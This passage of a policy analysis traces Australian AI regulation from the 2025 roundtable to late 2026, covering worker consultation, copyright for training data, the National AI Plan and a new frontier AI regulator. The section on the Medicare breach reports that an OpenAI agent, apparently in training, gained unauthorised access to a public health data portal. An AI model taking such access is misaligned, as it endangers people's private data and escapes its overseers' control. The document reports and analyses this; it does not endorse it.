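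### Consulting workers before or after the decision

The Productivity Commission pointed out that employers already had duties to consult employees. Under section 205 of the Fair Work Act, Australia's main workplace law, every enterprise agreement (a collective agreement on pay and conditions at a particular employer) must contain a clause requiring consultation on major changes likely to have a significant effect on employees. If the clause is missing, a model clause applies automatically. Modern awards, which set minimum pay and conditions, contain similar clauses.

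However, these clauses cover only major changes, and it is unsettled whether introducing AI counts as one. Parliament of Australia's *Additional challenges*, a chapter of a House of Representatives committee report on technology at work, explains that the employer first decides whether the effect on workers is significant. Workers who disagree can take a dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the workplace tribunal, which has the final say on that question and on whether any consultation was adequate. The clauses do offer protection, but employees may have to start a dispute to get it, and they may not know enough about the software to realise they should.

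Unions and business also disagreed about timing. The unions wanted talks before an employer committed to a tool, while staff could still change the outcome. The Minerals Council of Australia, a mining lobby group, objected in *Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025) that consultation before a decision would overturn long-standing rules and give unions "effective veto powers". This overstates the effect of consultation alone, which might delay a purchase but would leave the choice to the employer. The word "veto" fits only the ACTU's stronger demand, that the employer must reach an agreement.

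A case during the roundtable showed why unions cared about timing. Commonwealth Bank had decided to cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying a new AI voice bot would reduce call numbers. On 21 August, the last day of the meeting, it reversed the decision. Michael West Media's *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal* (2025) reported that the bank apologised to the employees and admitted it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations". The Finance Sector Union claimed victory.

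Two months earlier, the Business Council had cited the same bank as a model for using AI to halve the time it takes to verify a borrower's income, and had called such tools a win for staff. Both accounts can be true, and the reversal is a single case involving 45 jobs, so it doesn't show how often employers make this mistake. But it does show that a large, well-resourced company can misjudge which jobs AI has made unnecessary, and that its call-centre staff might have been able to warn it.

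Unions and business got on better in the Cabinet room than either had expected. McManus said there was "a lot of common ground", including that nobody wanted AI to destroy jobs. Willox said he had told the meeting that AI threatened business owners too, some of whom were looking at "their own future or extinction". Neither side had to concede much to agree on this, and it did not settle whether employers should have to consult earlier or whether Australia needed an AI Act. Chalmers left the question of an Act to a gap analysis, according to AdNews' *Unions to negotiate with freebooting AI scrapers*.

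In 2026 the government took the workplace dispute to a new body, the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum. Rishworth chairs the Forum, which brings together government, unions and employers. Its first ministerial meeting was on 29 April, according to HR Leader. The Australian Government's official directory lists the Forum as a "non-statutory advisory structure", so no legislation gives it power over employers.

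The day before that meeting, Rishworth accepted much of the unions' reasoning. She said employers should involve workers in adopting AI, retrain them, and share the gains through higher pay. She also said that talks between government, unions and employers do not, "and should not, involve a right of veto". The remark was about the Forum rather than individual workplaces, so it did not rule out the ACTU's agreements, but it gave the unions little reason to expect them.

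Rishworth's department was meanwhile reviewing whether workplace law suited the spread of AI. The review applied the Commission's method to the unions' question. Papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2026) list the review as a subject for the Forum's second meeting. The department's early labour-market data showed that the mix of jobs was not changing faster than usual, although growth had slowed slightly in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators.

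Later that year Rishworth told an employers' conference that the Forum's members had agreed to write best-practice guidance on adopting AI (Rishworth, in *Australian Industry Group PIR Conference*). Guidance is much weaker than the enforceable agreements the ACTU had asked for. In the same speech, she promised that a planned framework for government contracts would not require firms to have an enterprise agreement to receive public money. The same government seems unlikely to refuse funds to firms without AI agreements, though her promise was not about those.

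### Paying for the material that trains AI

The unions had more success on copyright. Training a model requires copying text, images or music at least temporarily, and in Australia this generally requires the copyright holder's permission. Australian law covers only copying done in Australia, so a company that trains its model in the United States is subject to American law for that training, even if it then sells the model to Australians.

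Australia's "fair dealing" exceptions to copyright allow copying only for purposes listed in the Copyright Act, such as research, criticism or reporting the news, and only if the copying is fair in the circumstances. American "fair use" is broader because it has no fixed list of purposes. In 2013 the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended adopting fair use or, failing that, adding text and data mining to the Australian list. It reasoned that copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the information in it, and that a machine searching for patterns uses only the information. The government indicated in 2017 that it was not inclined to adopt fair use.

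In August 2025 the Productivity Commission sought comment again on the narrower option, an exception that would still require any copying to be fair. It did not recommend the exception, and its own analysis gave the idea only modest support. Developers trained large models overseas, but the models were already available in Australia. An exception was unlikely to change that, and it was unclear whether it would bring any of the training to Australia. The Commission thought an exception could make more difference to small, specialised models, such as those built by research institutions and medical technology firms.

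Erin Madeley, chief executive of the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA), the union for journalists and performers, compared the Commission's interim report to "throwing Australia's creative and media workers under a bus", according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*. In *Unions and media bosses align on protecting creative workers and their industries* (2025), the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) accused the Commission of repeating the demands of multinational technology companies. Both treated the Commission's question about a copyright exception as a recommendation, but they had reason to take it seriously because an exception could cost some creators licence income.

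The Copyright Agency, which sells licences on behalf of many copyright holders, made the most developed case against the change. Its *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* argued that an exception was unnecessary because developers could already get material legally, including by buying licences. It also argued that an exception would eventually hurt developers, because they need new work and fewer people would invest in producing it. The agency's submission, *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025), added that Australia did not need an exception to attract data centres.

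Much depends on whether licences can cover what developers need. The agency's annual licence for businesses let staff put news articles into AI prompts, and it was discussing licences for whole datasets. Licensing can work for a newspaper archive with one owner, but it is much harder for the open web, where the material belongs to a vast number of people, many of whom no agency represents. The Business Council, which wanted copyright reform, pointed to the European Union, where developers may mine works they can lawfully access unless the copyright holder has opted out. This makes large collections easier to assemble but puts the burden of objecting on the creator.

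On 21 August McManus announced what she called a "breakthrough" with Farquhar at the roundtable the night before. According to AAP's *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal*, they had agreed to give it "a real good go at coming up with a model" for paying people whose work trains AI. The agreement was only to negotiate, and did not set a price or specify who would pay.

MEAA welcomed the deal and looked forward to joining the talks. Its *Big Tech agreement to 'Stop Creative Theft' a win for media* treated the deal as an admission by technology companies that they should pay. Organisations that own or manage copyright responded much less favourably. Creative industry bodies dismissed the claim of an agreement, according to The Guardian's *ACTU claims of agreement with tech firms over training AI dismissed* (2025), and the head of the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA)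 said technology companies should simply comply with existing law. News Corp took the same position in Capital Brief's *News Corp discredits AI payment talks between ACTU, Tech Council*.

Different interests probably explain the split. A record company or publisher can already refuse permission or charge for it, and talks about a new payment model might cast doubt on that right. A journalist or actor who does not own the copyright in the finished work has less to lose from such talks and might get a share of money that would otherwise go to the employer.

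The government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025 (Simpsons, a law firm, in *Productivity Commission recommends Australian Government wait and monitor the interaction*). ARIA (2026) argued the decision confirmed that commercial developers must get permission before training on copyrighted work. The decision does not stop developers from training models overseas under another country's rules.

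In its final report, dated 10 December and released on 19 December, the Productivity Commission called any change to copyright law "premature". It recommended that the government spend three years monitoring licences for open web material, creators' income from royalties, and the limits that foreign courts set on exceptions such as fair use. If the problems remained, the government could set up an independent review, which might consider whether copyright was still the right way to encourage new work. The Commission still believed that copyright law made Australia less attractive for training AI than its overseas competitors. But licensing markets were developing, and if foreign courts interpreted their exceptions narrowly, Australia's disadvantage could shrink without any change to its law.

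## What the government said and what it did next

Chalmers had views on AI regulation before the Commission gave him its advice. The press reported in June 2025 that he preferred light regulation, and on 3 August, two days before the interim report came out, he published an article calling for a "middle course". The phrase committed him to very little, because it could describe either a modest AI Act or a few amendments to existing law. He was more specific at the end of the roundtable.

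### The closing press conference

In *Press conference, Canberra*, on 21 August, Chalmers (2025) sorted the roundtable's results into three lists, all of which included AI: ten directions for reform on which he thought participants broadly agreed, work that ministers could do quickly, and subjects that needed more thought.

The sixth of the ten directions was to make AI "a national priority". The quick work was to speed up two plans. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, would speed up the National AI Capability Plan, the government's general strategy for AI. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, would speed up and release a plan for using AI in government. Both ministers had started work before the roundtable, so it mainly affected the plans' timing. Chalmers added that participants had given Ayres useful advice on "national interest principles on data centres", including the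 resources the centres consume.

The dispute over an AI Act went on the list for further work. Chalmers called the discussion "very heartening" because people had moved "a little bit closer together", though they had not reached a unanimous view. He said the government would do a gap analysis to see whether it could "meet our objectives with existing legislation, or whether it requires one overarching bill". He did not say which answer he expected, who would do the analysis or when it would finish.

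| The Commission's draft recommendation | Chalmers on 21 August |
|---|---|
| 1.1: complete, publish and act on the gap analyses | Promised a gap analysis, with no deadline and no commitment to publish it |
| 1.2: use AI-specific regulation only as a last resort | Left open the choice between existing legislation and an AI Act |
| 1.3: pause work on the mandatory guardrails | Announced no pause |

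Chalmers also used the term "gap analysis" somewhat differently from the Commission, which wanted a separate review of each field. He described a single piece of work that would settle whether Australia needed an Act.

Chalmers's silence on the guardrails made less practical difference than the table might suggest. The government could not put the guardrails into an AI Act before deciding whether to pass one, so the analysis was likely to delay them anyway. But his silence left businesses without the reassurance that the Commission had wanted for them.

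### How far the Commission influenced Chalmers

The evidence that the Commission influenced the government is mostly in timing and wording. Wood addressed the participants on the morning of the AI session, and Chalmers announced a gap analysis sixteen days after the Commission had recommended completing several. The Commission's influence is easier to see in his remarks on regulation in general. He wanted to encourage "a more effective balance between growth and risk" among regulators, which is close to the Commission's advice to regulate with growth in mind. He also asked the Commission to suggest how the government should measure its progress on better regulation.

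However, the government already had the idea of checking existing law first when the Commission's interim report came out on 5 August. *Economic Reform Roundtable Productivity* (2025), the Australian Treasury's background paper for the meeting, lists "analysis of the application of existing laws to AI" among the work of the government's first term, which ended with the May election. Treasury finished the paper no earlier than 5 August, but the work it describes was older, and the Commission itself had asked agencies to complete reviews they had already begun.

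Chalmers had requested the Commission's inquiry himself, and the Business Council was giving him similar advice. He already preferred light regulation, so his agreement with the Commission is weak evidence that its advice led him to that view.

Chalmers probably left the question of an AI Act open because of the unions. The ACTU still wanted an Act, and leaving the question open let him report progress without refusing them. The Commission's report does not explain this choice either, since simply adopting its position would have meant saying that AI-specific law was a last resort.

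Most likely, the Commission strengthened a preference Chalmers already had and gave him a respectable procedure for postponing the decision. His public statements before and after the interim report do not show a change of mind.

### The National AI Plan

Within two weeks, Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity, described the roundtable's AI results without mentioning an Act. He was speaking on 3 September at a symposium that the ACTU had helped to organise. In the speech, published by the Australian Treasury as *Fair work in the age of AI* (2025), he praised the unions' part in the roundtable and said the government had responded with "2 immediate steps": the public service plan and faster work on the capability plan. He left out the gap analysis, although his hosts had a strong interest in its result. He cited the Commission's finding that AI could raise productivity growth,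 but not its legal advice. One speech is weak evidence of a government's priorities, but it suggests that ministers were in no hurry to discuss an Act.

In November, Ayres and the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. Its tasks were advisory, like those of the institute the Business Council had proposed before the roundtable.

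The government published Ayres's strategy in December as the National AI Plan. On the question Chalmers had left open, the government chose voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to existing laws over a single comprehensive framework, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). It also set aside the ten mandatory guardrails without tying their return to any review, which went further than the pause the Commission had proposed.

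If the Commission's advice influenced any decision about AI law, it was most likely this one. The plan came four months after the interim report and followed the same order, starting with existing law. But the main business groups had wanted much the same result, and the available evidence is not enough to separate their influence from the Commission's.

The Productivity Commission published its final report on 19 December, too late to affect the plan. It again recommended relying on existing laws and regulators, with technology-specific rules "only as a last resort", and noted that the government had already committed to using existing laws. It also kept its estimate of the productivity gains from AI.

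A Senate committee had reached the opposite conclusion in November 2024 and urged the government to pass dedicated AI legislation. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, more than sixteen months later. It described AI as "a powerful general-purpose technology" and compared it to electricity and the internet. The comparison fits the policy of the time, because Australia has no single statute governing all uses of electricity or the internet either.

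### The change of course in July 2026

On 15 July 2026, Albanese announced that the government would legislate national standards for AI. He told an audience at the University of Sydney that AI "is a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media" (Matulionyte 2026, *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*). A new Office of AI in his own department would draft the standards, and he expected legislation to reach Parliament in early 2027. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body, called this a "significant policy pivot" in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Baker McKenzie also saw a shift away from the National AI Plan.

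The government had turned back towards legislation, but had not revived the guardrails. Most of the specific duties in its announcement, *AI in Australia's interests*, concern large data centres. Their operators would have to underwrite new power supplies, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, reduce their power use when the grid needs it, and use water as efficiently as possible. The government also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. None of this would require a bank to test the software it uses to assess loans, or an employer to explain how a program ranked job applicants.

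The data-centre rules are more clearly connected to the roundtable than to the Commission, since participants had discussed data centres with Ayres in the Cabinet room. They are also hard to classify under the Commission's distinction between technology-neutral and AI-specific rules. A data centre puts the same load on the grid whether it trains a language model or stores photographs. A rule that covers every large data centre is therefore arguably technology-neutral, even though it is part of the Australian Standards for AI.

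Five days after the speech, six ministers published a list of safety priorities that was much closer to the Commission's method. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* assigned each subject to the minister already responsible for it:

- a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design their products with safety in mind and act on potential harms in advance;
- a second round of changes to privacy law;
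- safety in workplaces that use AI;
- possible changes to consumer law, to deal with risks such as retailers using surveillance to set prices and AI agents that buy things for people;
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

Ministers could do all of this without an overarching Act. But neither July announcement mentions the gap analysis that Chalmers promised eleven months earlier, so it is unclear whether ministers chose these five subjects based on any such review.

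The duty of care had become a bill by November, when the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on it in *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would amend the Online Safety Act and covers risk assessments, protections for children, age checks and complaints. The committee's background to the bill includes an independent review of that Act. The Commission had recommended roughly this process of reviewing one field and then amending its main statute, although online safety law was already changing for reasons that had little to do with the Commission.

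On 20 August 2026, a year after the roundtable's AI session, both Houses of Parliament created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its many subjects included whether existing laws were adequate, close to what Chalmers had wanted the gap analysis to establish. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Clayton Utz, observed in *From patchwork to playbook* that businesses already faced "a crowded field of AI inquiries, standards and expectations". The Commission had hoped to spare investors this kind of uncertainty.

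### The Medicare breach and a new regulator

A security breach then drew attention to the companies that build the most capable models. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal linked to Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of the breach only in September, when the government commissioned a rapid review.

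The breach exposed a weakness in relying on existing law. Hacking is already a crime, but the offence is hard to apply when no person chose to break in. The industry department had warned of this general problem in 2024. The three-month delay was a separate problem, which a law requiring companies to report such incidents could address.

On 12 October, before its final report, the Joint Select Committee wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting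 of similar incidents. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that critics accused the government of vetting the letter. That is a reason for some caution in treating it as wholly independent advice.

Four weeks later, on 10 November, Albanese announced legislation to set safety and security standards for companies with the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models, and a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have three main duties: to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could seek significant penalties. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that developers would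 have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. At least one committed the government only to considering compulsory reporting and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. His own announcement went further on reporting.

These duties partly revive the industry department's 2024 proposals for general-purpose models. The new scheme is narrower, since Albanese named only frontier companies, but more definite, because the department had not decided whether to create a regulator.

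The sequence roughly fits two warnings from 2025. Brennan and colleagues said that a permissive approach might last only until a scandal forced a sudden change of policy. Davis and colleagues feared that a crisis during the Commission's proposed pause would push Parliament into legislating badly. But Albanese had promised AI legislation in July, before the public knew about the breach, so the breach explains the regulator better than it explains the return to legislation. Parliament has also not yet passed an Act, so no one can judge whether it has legislated badly.

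It is also doubtful that the ten guardrails would have prevented the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model misused the internet, which suggests the agent was still in training when the breach occurred. The guardrails' main check, the conformity assessment, applied before a company placed a system on the Australian market. A company training a model overseas might not have reached that stage.

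### The parliamentary committee's report

The Joint Select Committee had delivered its final report by 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations. One was for an AI Safety Regulator, which the committee noted Albanese had already announced, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee's October letter is more likely than the final report to have had some influence, because it asked for independent checks before Albanese promised them, although the rapid review was considering similar problems at the same time.

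The committee also wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It recommended national standards for data centres' use of energy and water, computing capacity reserved for domestic use, and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It did not want Australia merely to follow the larger AI powers. In 2025 the Commission had advised something close to following them, saying that Australia should generally be a "regulation taker".

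A regulator for frontier companies would still be much narrower than an overarching AI Act. It would oversee the developers of the most advanced models, while hospitals using diagnostic software and employers screening CVs would continue to answer to existing regulators. Chalmers had presented a choice between existing legislation and "one overarching bill". By November 2026 the government was planning something in between, with existing law covering most uses of AI and new statutory duties for large data centres and frontier developers.

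The frontier rules might pass the Commission's last-resort test, because a technology-neutral law probably could not require an independent evaluation of an AI model, and the medical-device and consumer regulators probably could not do the work under their present powers. But the government reached this position after a security breach, and did not present it as the result of the gap analysis.

The committee's recommendations went to the government for consideration, and none was law when the report appeared. Albanese's 10 November announcement, made before the committee finished, is the closest thing to a government response.
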